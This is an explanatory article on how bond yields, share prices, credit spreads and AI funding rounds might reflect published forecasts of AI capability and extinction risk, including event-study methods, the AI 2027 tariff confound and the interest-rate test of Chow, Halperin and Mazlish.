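# How markets and investors respond to published forecasts of AI capability and risk

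## Published AI forecasts and the prices that could respond to them

Forecasters, research groups and the heads of AI companies publish predictions of how capable and how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) will become, and when. Many predict changes large enough to alter the value of almost everything investors own, so economists have begun to look for traces of these forecasts in the interest rates governments pay, share prices, the terms on which companies borrow, and funding for AI laboratories.

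In November 2026, investors showed about their usual demand for thirty-year US government debt two days after a new forecast of runaway AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the update on 10 November under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In one ending of the group's best-known scenario, such systems kill humanity. The update soon appeared among the listed factors on the public forecasting platform Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where the combined estimate stood at 15 April 2030. On 12 November, the US Treasury borrowed $25 billion at 5.441% a year, with the final repayment due in 2056. Investors bid for 2.36 times the amount on offer, according to Yicai's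 *美国30年期国债发行需求不及预期 中标收益率高于发行前水平* (2026), almost exactly the average of the previous six sales.

A thirty-year Treasury rate of 5.441% is broadly ordinary. The long-term average in YCharts' *30 Year Treasury Rate* is 4.74%, and the peak, in 1981, was 15.21%. The rate is high for this century, though. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that the thirty-year rate touched 5.69% at the start of October, a 24-year high. Still, a lender who expected the economy to be unrecognisable by 2030, or expected no one to be alive to be repaid, would presumably want more than 0.7 percentage points above the average rate.

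### Four kinds of published forecast

A published forecast is a public claim about future AI capability or danger. These claims come in four forms, which give investors very different information.

Dated or probabilistic predictions are the easiest to compare with a price. Metaculus combines the answers of about 1,900 people to its question on when general AI will arrive. In June 2026 its estimate was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. About five months later the estimate was April 2030, almost three years sooner. Nobody on the platform buys or sells anything, and participants who are wrong lose no money. The platform's forecasts of danger are conditional. Participants gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will come from a failure of AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. Before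 comparing these forecasts with a price, an investor has to estimate the chance that a global catastrophe occurs at all. If that chance were 20% (a number chosen only for the arithmetic), the probability of an AI catastrophe that severe would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 1.5%.

The leading example of a narrative scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company through an intelligence explosion to two alternative endings, one of them fatal to humanity. The scenario describes a mechanism and a sequence of events, but its dates are less certain than the story makes them look, and the group revises them separately.

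Financial writers produce economic scenarios, which start from AI's effects on wages, spending and debts. The best known is the Citrini essay of February 2026, a mock memo dated June 2028. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) recounts its scenario, in which companies replace white-collar workers with AI and consumer demand shrinks.

Finally, the people who run AI companies issue warnings. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Other warnings carry no date or probability, such as the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in 2023. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with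 18 months of actual progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months arrived in six to eighteen. AI researchers, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) all expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders' record on capability is some reason not to dismiss their warnings as salesmanship, but it does not establish that they are right about danger.

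Capability news, unlike a forecast, is evidence of what AI can already do, such as a model release, a test result or a product launch. The distinction matters because forecasters base their forecasts largely on capability news. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at software work that an AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Part of the shift came from the research group METR's results for three newly evaluated models. METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the time they take a person. Kokotajlo had assumed that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and now assumed it doubled every four. He also lowered the task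 length he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

Anyone could have looked at those models before the update appeared on 2 April. The update added an inference from them. If shares had jumped that day, investors might have been responding to the inference, or responding late to the models. Only a response to the inference would be uptake, meaning the extent to which a published forecast changes prices, lending terms or funding decisions.

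### What the prices are, and which expectations enter them

A share is part-ownership of a company and entitles its holder to part of whatever the company pays out. Its price is what investors will pay today for all those future payouts, with later ones discounted because money later is worth less than money now. In the simplest textbook case, where payouts grow at a constant rate forever, the price equals next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth rate. With a payout of $5, a demanded return of 7% and growth of 2%, the share is worth 5 / (0.07 − 0.02), or $100. A forecast that persuades investors to expect growth of 3% raises it to $125. Forecasts can therefore move share prices by changing expected profits, upward for a company that sells AI and downward for one that AI may replace. They can also move prices by changing how likely investors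 think they are to live to receive the payouts.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the borrower repays. Because the borrower's payments are fixed, the yield falls when the price rises. On 25 November 2026, according to figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026), the price of the thirty-year US bond rose from $101.25 to about $102.13 per $100 of debt, and the yield fell by 0.058 percentage points, or about six basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

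A bond's real yield is its yield minus expected inflation. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, gives the example of a bond that yields 3% when buyers expect inflation of 2%, so its real yield is about 1%. The amount owed on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), a class of US government debt, rises and falls with consumer prices, so their market yield is already a real one, as the notes to FRED's *30-Year 1.0% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 2/15/2049* explain. Expectations about growth and survival matter most for real yields in the AI case. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, and that scarcer savings make borrowing more expensive.

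Companies pay more to borrow than the US government does because they are more likely to default. The credit spread is the extra yield on a company's bond over a government bond of the same maturity. As a rule of thumb, it compensates lenders for the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan they would then lose. A 2% chance of default and a 60% loss imply a spread of about 1.2 percentage points, or 120 basis points. A forecast that AI will soon write most software could widen the spread of a software company and narrow that of a company that rents out computing power. A forecast of human extinction should affect spreads less than yields, because neither companies nor the government would repay their loans.

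Many AI companies, and most young ones, have no publicly traded shares. They raise money in private funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to a few chosen investors at a negotiated price. If investors pay $10 billion for 5% of a company, the round values it at $200 billion. Such valuations rest mostly on the expectation of very large profits many years away. Rounds take place months apart, so there is no daily price, and the valuation reflects only the views of those who agreed to buy. Investors who think it absurd stay away, whereas in a public market they could sell. A high valuation in a private round is therefore evidence that some investors believe an ambitious forecast, but weak evidence of what investors in general believe.

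### What an unmoved price can mean

Most arguments about whether markets respond to AI forecasts rest on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably earn excess returns by trading on what is public. If public information showed that a share was too cheap, people would buy it until it no longer was. Chow and colleagues add that an efficient price is a best guess and almost certainly wrong, but no one can tell from public information whether it is too high or too low.

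They support the hypothesis with two striking cases. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices appear to have singled out the responsible supplier before any definitive public finding. The economist Armen Alchian noticed that the share price of producers of lithium, the secret ingredient in the hydrogen bomb, rose 461% after the announcement of bomb tests in 1954, while the share prices of companies producing other candidate metals stayed flat. But both cases concern something that had already happened, involved a handful of identifiable companies, and had an answer that insiders knew. In the terms used above, they resemble capability news far more than a forecast about 2030.

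The hypothesis is also hard to test. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 point that you need a theory of the right price to call a price wrong, so any test of market efficiency also tests that theory. They prefer to ask how quickly prices absorb information, and think that for most things the answer is "pretty fast".

If prices already reflect what investors expect, only the unexpected part of a publication should move them. Imagine a share worth $150 if a certain AI breakthrough comes by 2030 and $100 if it does not. Investors who put the chance at 40% will pay $120. If a respected group then publishes an estimate of 40%, the price should stay the same, however dramatic the text, because the estimate matches what investors already believe. If the group instead publishes 60% and investors, giving it some weight, move to 44%, the price rises by $2. The size of the move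 depends on how far the forecast differs from prior opinion, how much investors trust the forecaster, and how much the breakthrough would change the share's value, which is $50 in this example.

If a price doesn't change after a forecast is published, investors may have already known the content, read it and not believed it, or believed it but found that its effects on the price cancelled out. In the example of the $100 share, suppose a forecast of faster growth raises expected payout growth from 2% to 3%. If faster growth also raises interest rates, investors may demand a return of 8% instead of 7%, and the price is still 5 / (0.08 − 0.03) = $100. Chow and colleagues argue that beneficial AI could even lower share prices by raising interest rates.

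### Level and change

Looking at the level of a price, as well as whether it moved, can partly resolve this ambiguity. The price should already reflect a forecast that investors knew and accepted before it was published, but not one they disbelieve. People who argue about markets and AI often confuse what the level of a price implies about the future investors expect with how the price changes when a forecast appears.

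The level of real yields is hard to interpret. According to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, the thirty-year US real yield has averaged 1.14%. It fell to a low of −0.44% in November 2021 and stood at 2.72% on 11 June 2026. Robertson reported that it was around 3% by mid-August, near an 18-year high. The latest ten-year figure is 2.91%, for 2 December, from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). It is therefore a stretch to call the government's real borrowing costs ordinary, and they have risen, as believers in short AI timelines would expect.

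Rising long-term yields could also reflect government deficits. In a poll in Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), about 80% of a panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) argues that US data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, The News International reported. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank also thought that yields might reflect a coming productivity boom, according to *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026).

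Even the AI share of the rise in yields has more than one cause. Robertson notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and their peers had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025. Selling that many bonds pushes yields up whether or not any buyer has read a forecast, so that part of the rise is not a response to forecasts. The part that comes from growth expectations could be, though investors may have formed those expectations from company earnings or from using the products.

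Looking at the change in yields over a short period removes many of these difficulties, because deficits and demography barely move in a day, but it introduces others. On 15 October 2026 the thirty-year yield fell by 10 basis points to 5.43%, despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports that would normally have pushed it up. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to worry about AI. The Clark Center Forum column also suggests that doubts about AI investment had led some investors to move from AI-related shares into bonds. Two weeks earlier, ING had described AI as raising yields. Both views can be right, because if hopes of AI-driven growth help to hold a yield up, a scare about those hopes should lower it, even if it remains high. But investors moving to safer assets would produce the same fall, even if they had no view about long-run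 growth.

A price change around a forecast's publication date also misses whatever investors take months to absorb, and it includes the effects of everything else that happened in those days. The thirty-year yield was up about 9 basis points on the day of the November auction. Morningstar recorded that it then fell for eight trading days in a row, by a total of 24.5 basis points. Someone looking for an effect of the AI Futures Project's update could cite either move as evidence.

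## How researchers measure a market reaction

Economists measure a market reaction with an event study, which compares price changes around a dated event with the changes they would have expected without it. This guards against researchers looking at the prices first and then choosing dates that produce the result they want. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. Modern researchers also adjust for movements in the rest of the market.

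### The steps of an event study

The researcher first dates the event. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (2023) stresses that the right date is the day investors first learned the news, which for a merger is usually the day the companies announced it. The researcher then chooses an event window, the days around the event over which price changes count. The window normally includes the day after the announcement, because companies often publish news after the exchange has closed. Including earlier days can capture price changes caused by leaks.

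Next comes the expected return, usually from the market model. Using a period that ends before the event window (120 trading days is common), the researcher estimates two numbers for each share. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and beta is how far the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. The part of the return that the market does not explain is the abnormal return:

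abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

If a share has an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.2, and the market falls by 1% on the day of the event, the model predicts that the share will fall by 1.2%. If the share instead falls by 6%, its abnormal return is −6% − (−1.2%) = −4.8%. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns for each day in the window to get a cumulative abnormal return, then checks whether chance could have produced it.

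Suppose that on ordinary days this share's return differs from the model's prediction by about 2% (the standard deviation of the residual, the part of the return the model doesn't explain). The fall of 4.8% is then 2.4 standard deviations. If the residuals followed a normal distribution, one at least this large, up or down, would occur on about four trading days a year, and real shares have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies. A single such fall on the day of a forecast is therefore only weak evidence that the forecast moved the price, especially if the researcher looked at that share because it had fallen.

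Longer windows make detection harder, because the usual random miss grows with the square root of the number of days. For this share it is about 3.5% over three days and nearly 13% over 41 days, the window in MacKinlay's main example. Over 41 days, the same 4.8% would be too small to distinguish from a random miss. If investors need weeks to absorb a forecast, researchers need a long window to capture the reaction, and they can then detect it only if it is very large.

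Researchers normally deal with this problem by averaging many events. MacKinlay's example uses 600 earnings announcements by thirty large US companies. It also measures the surprise in each announcement by comparing the company's earnings with the average of analysts' forecasts. Earnings more than 2.5% above that average count as good news (189 cases), and earnings more than 2.5% below it count as bad news (238 cases). Averaging over 189 independent events shrinks a daily error of 2% to about 0.15%, so researchers can detect quite small effects. They can't average many events or measure surprise in this way for published AI forecasts, because only a handful have been prominent and nobody collects investors' guesses about a scenario before it appears.

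A forecast that persuaded investors to expect explosive growth, or extinction, should move nearly every share, so the market model, which subtracts the market's return, would remove most of the effect. The model suits forecasts that help some companies and hurt others. To measure economy-wide effects, researchers do better to study bond yields and compare the changes around the event with those on other dates.

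### Chance, many assets and crowded calendars

A permutation test makes that comparison without assuming a normal distribution. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) use one in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which studies US bond yields around thirty dates on which AI companies released models. They repeat the whole calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the real dates with randomly drawn trading days. If 125 of the random sets of dates produce a larger fall in yields than the real one, the p-value is about 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect. It is double the 2.5% of random sets with a larger fall because a rise would have counted too. The random days include inflation reports, central bank meetings and other events that move bonds, so the test accounts for the usual effects of other news.

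Andrews and Farboodi give each random calendar the same number of dates per year as the real one, which has six release dates in 2023 and sixteen in 2025. Otherwise, anything unusual about the 2025 bond market could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The test still assumes that release dates are random within a year, which is false if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. Their second test therefore keeps the real calendar and shifts the yield series relative to it by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test instead assumes that yield changes behave alike throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, which excludes every release after 7 July 2025.

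Testing many assets also raises the risk of a false positive. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated shares at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" reaction even if nothing has happened to any of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, but that is needlessly strict for bonds because their yields move together. Andrews and Farboodi instead compare the largest move among all the bonds on the real calendar with the largest move on each random calendar.

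Overlapping windows make it harder to isolate the effect of each release. Their main window runs from thirty trading days before a release to thirty after, 61 days in all. With sixteen release dates in 2025, a typical trading day that year fell inside about four windows, so a simple average would count one fall in yields about four times. To account for this, they use a regression that treats each day's change as the sum of contributions from all nearby releases. They acknowledge that this works exactly only if every release has the same effect, and GPT-5 and a minor Grok update presumably had different effects. The same problem arises with forecasters who publish quarterly updates, because other people's essays and warnings appear between those updates.

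### Why *AI 2027* cannot serve as a test

The publication of a dramatic scenario is a useful natural experiment only if no other major news is moving prices at the same time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is dated 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced a 10% tariff on most US imports and much higher tariffs on dozens of countries, so price changes after its publication may reflect the tariffs.

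The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.84% on 3 April, its worst day since June 2020, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.97%, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends with heavy losses as Trump tariffs ignite*. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 7.8%. The S&P 500 falls by 3% or more on almost four days a year on average, but it had done so on only two days since September 2022, according to Axios' *Trump tariffs send stocks spiraling to worst day in 5 years* (2025).

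A permutation test on the index would give a highly significant result for the day *AI 2027* was published, with a p-value of about 0.002, because no fall in the previous 1,200 or so trading days was as large. This would show that the day was unusual, but not that investors were responding to the forecast. Comparison with random dates accounts for background news when a researcher has many events, but with only one it can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of another event on the same day.

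The market model doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on the beta used. If Nvidia's beta was 1.2, the model predicts a fall of 5.8% and the abnormal return is −2.0%. With a beta of 1.6 the abnormal return is almost zero, and with a beta of 2 it is +1.9%. These betas are illustrative, but plausible values for a volatile technology share can change the sign. Even a perfectly measured abnormal return would combine the effects of the two events, because tariffs hit some companies much harder than others. Apple, which fell 9.2%, faced a combined 54% tariff on goods from China, where it does much of its manufacturing.

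Moves in bond yields were no easier to interpret. Reuters' *US stocks post biggest drop since 2020, dollar falls* describes investors moving into bonds and the yen for safety, and traders also raised their bets on interest rate cuts. Demand for bonds and expected rate cuts both push yields down. If *AI 2027* had convinced some investors to save less, which should push yields up, a much larger fall would have hidden the effect. Extending the window to the next day would add the effects of a US employment report and a speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve.

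Journalists attributed the fall to tariffs, and the pattern of losses supports them. Nike fell 14.4% and Ralph Lauren 16.3% after new tariffs on the Asian countries where such companies make their goods, while makers of everyday consumer products gained slightly. Investors reacting to a story about superintelligence would have had no reason to sell clothing companies faster than Nvidia. *AI 2027* could still have moved the index by half a percentage point in either direction without anyone being able to detect it.

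Even without other major news that day, the publication date would have been a doubtful starting point for measuring a market reaction. Hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, and the scenario drew on more than a dozen role-playing exercises with hundreds of participants. One member of the team also helps manage an AI venture fund. So some of the people most likely to act on the forecast knew roughly what was in it before 3 April. The published date also doesn't include a time, so a researcher cannot tell whether US markets were open when the site went up.

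Most potential readers, however, heard of the scenario much later. Its lead researchers discussed it on a podcast on 15 April (Frazier and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*), and the *New York Times* published an interview on 15 May (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). A window from publication to that interview covers thirty trading days and six weeks of tariff news. Over thirty trading days, the share in the worked example would usually differ from its predicted return by about 11%. A longer window would eventually include a different forecast, because Kokotajlo later moved his dates back (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

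### Dates chosen after the fall

When news spreads slowly, researchers may be tempted to choose which dates to study by looking at when prices moved. DeepSeek R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, came out on 20 January 2025, but Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, measures returns from 24 to 27 January because market commentators dated the reaction to that period. Taboga calls the exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary and treats the returns as descriptive. Companies were also reporting earnings that week, and other news can either offset a reaction or add to it, so the effect of the release could be larger or smaller than the measured falls.

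A window that begins when commentators noticed a fall will contain a fall. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) has a related problem. It applies the market model to several dates of AI news and bases its main regression on one of them, 24 February 2026, partly because that date separated the companies most sharply. An ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of results from a date chosen this way. A fairer permutation test would select dates from the random calendars in the same way, for example by comparing the DeepSeek fall with the worst two-day fall in each randomly chosen fortnight.

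Newspapers are similarly selective about published forecasts. If shares fall on a day when investors are sharing an alarming essay, reporters can cite it as the cause, but they have no market story to write if an equally alarming essay appears and prices don't move. A list of reactions compiled from the press will therefore overstate how much investors respond to forecasts, even if every attribution in it is reasonable.

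### Other instruments

Forecasting platforms can supply some of the missing information about surprise. Andrews and Farboodi label a release FASTER if the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier around the time of the release, and SLOWER if it moved later. A researcher could do the same with published scenarios, and a revision on the platform would suggest that some forecasters had taken the scenario seriously. But forecasters are a different group from investors, and Andrews and Farboodi expect them to update more slowly than markets because they have no money at stake. The Metaculus question is also narrow. It requires a single system that passes a demanding conversational test, performs well on knowledge benchmarks and has general robotic abilities, whereas a company's profits may depend on software without any robotic abilities.

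Option prices measure how large a move investors are preparing for. An option is the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price by a fixed date, and it costs more when traders expect larger swings. The VIX, an index calculated from options on the S&P 500, closed above 30 on 3 April 2025, which corresponds to expected daily moves of roughly 1.9%. Options that pay out only after a crash can also show whether investors are buying protection against disaster, though no option can pay its owner after human extinction. Option prices don't show what investors fear will cause a move, and most options expire too soon to bear on a forecast about 2030.

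Some researchers sort companies by their exposure to AI, then compare the returns of the most and least exposed. Gong, for instance, scores companies by how often terms such as COBOL (an old programming language) and mainframe appear in their regulatory filings, on the theory that AI coding tools threaten those who maintain old systems. Such comparisons can show whether investors distinguish between companies as a forecast implies they should. News that affects both groups equally cancels out, but so does any effect of the forecast that is common to both. Exposure to AI also often coincides with exposure to something else. Dell, which sells servers for AI, lost more than 15% on 3 April 2025, for example, alongside the clothing companies.

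Researchers can count mentions of AI in company earnings calls, or have a language model score how optimistic managers sound. The transcripts can show when executives began to discuss a subject and whether investors' representatives were asking about it. But most large US companies hold these calls once a quarter, which is too infrequent to separate the effect of a forecast from that of the model releases around it. Managers also have an interest in sounding well prepared for AI.

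Researchers can also survey investors directly. In May 2026 the research company Pureprofile surveyed 100 senior professional investors who together managed $513 billion, and 96% expected more computing power to bring a breakthrough in AI, according to Family Wealth Report's *Pro Investors Think AI-Induced Growth Booster Is Close*. Robocap, a fund manager that invests in AI, commissioned the survey, which is some reason for caution. In a larger survey of 1,000 affluent Americans, reported in Portfolio Adviser's *Janus Henderson* (2026), 67% worried about an AI bubble or a market correction within a year, and 61% expected AI to help markets in the long run. At least 28% must have held both opinions, and it is hard to tell from those answers whether they were buying or selling. A single survey also cannot show whether any forecast changed investors' minds.

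### Experiments on investors

An experiment could settle that last point by showing a published AI forecast to a random half of a group of investors, showing the others nothing, and tracking what both halves did with their money. Because the halves would be chosen at random, outside events such as tariffs and earnings seasons would affect both alike. No one appears to have published such a study.

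Beutel and Stockerl (2024), in *Beliefs about AI and Financial Markets*, designed a survey experiment at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. They planned to survey about 9,000 companies and 4,000 households in the last quarter of 2024. A third of each sample would read about the likely benefits of AI, a third about its potential risks, and a third would read nothing. The registered outcomes include expected share returns and economic growth, which are beliefs rather than trades. The registry entry contains no results, and Beutel's list of papers, which includes versions dated February 2026, has none on beliefs about AI.

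The remaining evidence comes from experiments on related subjects. In one published in 2021 by Beutel, Stockerl and Norbert Metiu, people who read a central bank's warning about financial stability thought a crisis was more likely and wanted fewer risky assets. So a warning alone can change what people want to own, at least when it comes from a central bank. In newer work, Beutel and Stockerl find that households adjust their portfolios only when they come to think an extreme event is more likely. If the same holds for AI, alarming forecasts might lead households to change their investments, while reassuring ones would not.

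In *Home Price Expectations and Spending*, Chopra, Roth and Wohlfart (2024) randomly gave US households different expert forecasts of long-run house prices and then tracked their purchases, which comes nearest to the right design. Renters who expected higher prices cut their spending, while homeowners' spending did not respond. An average over all households would have hidden some of this difference. Owners of chip shares and owners of software shares could similarly draw opposite conclusions from the same AI forecast.

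Investors may also not act on new information until a later event makes it relevant. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told half of a group of retail investors that past market returns had historically been almost no guide to future returns. Among investors who had previously expected falls to reverse, those given this information bought significantly less during the Covid-19 crash, months later, than those who were not. The researchers could see this because they had the investors' account records. An event study with a window of a few days would have recorded no reaction.

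People can change their beliefs without changing their decisions. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) told German tax advisers how much of the work in their profession machines could do, which most had underestimated. The advisers then thought automation more likely and expected higher productivity and better financial results, but they didn't change their short-run hiring plans. They were employers, but investors behave similarly. *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investments*, by Andries, Bianchi and colleagues, starts from the finding that investors change their portfolios too little when their own forecasts of returns change. An AI forecast could therefore persuade many of its readers but have little effect on prices.

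## What long-term interest rates imply about AI forecasts

Unlike an event study, a test based on long-term interest rates does not need a date on which investors learned something new. On any day, a researcher can compare the real yield on a thirty-year government bond with the yield that would make sense if investors believed a particular forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test in a forum post in January 2023 and set it out formally later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. The test concerns transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival. For their calculations, they define this as either economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction. The thirty-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%. From this, Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not assign a high probability to either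 outcome in the next thirty to fifty years, or else that bond prices were badly wrong.

### Why riches and extinction should both raise interest rates

Suppose someone can either spend $1 today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. They will lend only if the repayment is worth at least as much to them as the dollar is now, which depends on four quantities:

- ρ (rho) is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount future satisfaction simply because it comes later.
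- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- γ (gamma) is aversion to uneven consumption. It sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much satisfaction from an extra dollar.
- δ (delta) is the yearly probability of extinction.

If consumption grows by a factor of e^g over the year, an extra dollar next year brings e^(−γg) times the satisfaction of an extra dollar now. Impatience multiplies this by e^(−ρ), and the risk of extinction multiplies it by about e^(−δ). The lender gets back e^r dollars, so lending and spending are equally attractive when

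e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−γg) × e^(−δ) = 1

Taking logarithms gives

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

If the interest rate were lower than this, many people would want to borrow, few would want to lend, and the rate would rise. With impatience of 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues calculate that growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, while no real rate in their data had exceeded 5%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it from 3% to 8%. The main advantage of using interest rates is that they should rise with both hopes of growth and fears of extinction, whereas share prices may rise with the former and fall with the latter.

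Uncertainty about growth works in the opposite direction. If g is now average expected growth and s² is its variance, then for normally distributed growth rates the formula becomes

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²s²

A safe bond pays the same amount whether the economy booms or stagnates, and that payment is worth most to people if they turn out to be poor. The bond therefore serves partly as insurance, so people accept a lower yield on it. If growth in a given year is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, average growth is 16%, and the formula without its last term gives a rate of 17%. The last term lowers that rate by about one percentage point. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that news that raises expected growth could even lower real rates if it also makes growth uncertain enough.

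### What a low yield rules out

Over thirty years, uncertainty matters far more. Suppose growth is 2% for ten years and then jumps to 30% for the next twenty, with ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no risk of extinction. The yearly real rate is 3% before the jump and 31% after it. The thirty-year yield is about 21.7%, the average over the thirty years, if investors are certain of the jump, and 3% if they are certain it won't happen.

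Investors who give the jump a 50% chance would demand a yield of about 5.3%. This is well below 12.3%, the approximate midpoint between the yields for the two futures, because investors would average the bond's prices rather than its yields. A bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in a single payment after thirty years is worth $40.66 today to someone who knows that growth will stay at 2%. It is worth 15 cents to someone who knows that the jump is coming, since $100 will mean almost nothing to them by then. An investor who thinks the two futures equally likely would pay the average, $20.40, which gives a yield of 5.3%.

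| Chance of the jump | Value today of $100 in thirty years | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.00% |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% |
| 25% | $30.53 | 3.95% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.30% |
| 75% | $10.28 | 7.58% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.57% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.67% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth would add only 0.35 percentage points to the yield, and long-term yields often move more than that in a few months for ordinary reasons. A yield near 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth, but hardly any evidence against a modest probability of it.

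The same arithmetic applies to extinction. If growth stays at 2% and humanity has a 10% chance of dying out within thirty years, the bond is worth 90% of $40.66, and the yield is again 3.35%. Either outcome makes the repayment almost worthless to the lender. The thirty-year yield therefore can't show which outcome investors have in mind, and it is a poor guide to when they expect it.

In the forum post, Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines, of zero to ten years. That is too strong if it means that investors gave those timelines no weight, but it is fair as a reply to forecasters who think transformative AI more likely than not. When Chow and colleagues put the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's probabilities into a standard growth model, they got real rates well above those of the time. Cotra's median date was 2050 in her 2020 forecast and 2040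 in her 2022 update, so she gave transformative AI roughly even odds or better within thirty years, and at such odds the yield responds strongly. Halperin was milder in a more recent interview with the Mercatus Center, saying that financial markets did not seem to be predicting a new industrial revolution "with any strong degree of confidence".

The test also applies only to forecasts of growth or extinction, but most published forecasts are about capability. An investor who accepted the Metaculus date of April 2030 for general AI would have no reason to sell bonds if they also expected regulation and slow adoption to hold growth to 4% for decades afterwards.

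### Evidence from growth and from fear of death

If people don't save and borrow as the formula assumes, a low yield is weak evidence of what they expect. To check whether they do, Chow and colleagues used surveys in which professional forecasters in 89 countries predicted growth and inflation ten years ahead. They compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates, after subtracting an estimate of each government's default risk. In the countries with inflation-linked bonds, real rates were 0.65 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected consumption growth (418 observations) and 0.60 points higher for each extra point of expected GDP growth (396 observations). Both results were highly significant. For the larger group of countries, they had to calculate real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, and the increase fell to 0.19 points for both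 measures (2,036 and 1,704 observations).

They put more trust in changes over time, since errors in estimating a country's default risk partly cancel out. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by 0.23 to 0.99 points from one survey to the next, and by 0.40 to 0.89 points over five years. The average across all the regressions on changes was 0.53. Using that as the estimate of γ makes the predicted effect of AI smaller than in the example above, and certainty about the jump would then give a thirty-year yield of about 12%.

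These results show a real but weak connection. Changes in expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates, and the authors accept that many other things affect those rates. To avoid outliers, they removed cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The coefficients kept their sign and mostly stayed significant when they put those cases back. The main estimates therefore come from small revisions to ordinary forecasts, but the AI argument applies them to a jump more than fifty times as large as any of those revisions. The estimates also don't establish that growth expectations cause rates to rise. The authors planned to show this with announcements of new patents, but that part of the November 2023 version reads only "In progress".

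They also tested whether real yields predicted later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. High yields tended to come before high growth, although the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. Taking the relationship "far too seriously", in their words, they calculated that the US ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied average growth of 2.6% over the next decade, and that the British yield of −0.2% implied 0.7%. Extending a line through those two points to today's US yield of 2.91% gives growth of about 4%, which would be remarkable for a decade but far below explosive growth.

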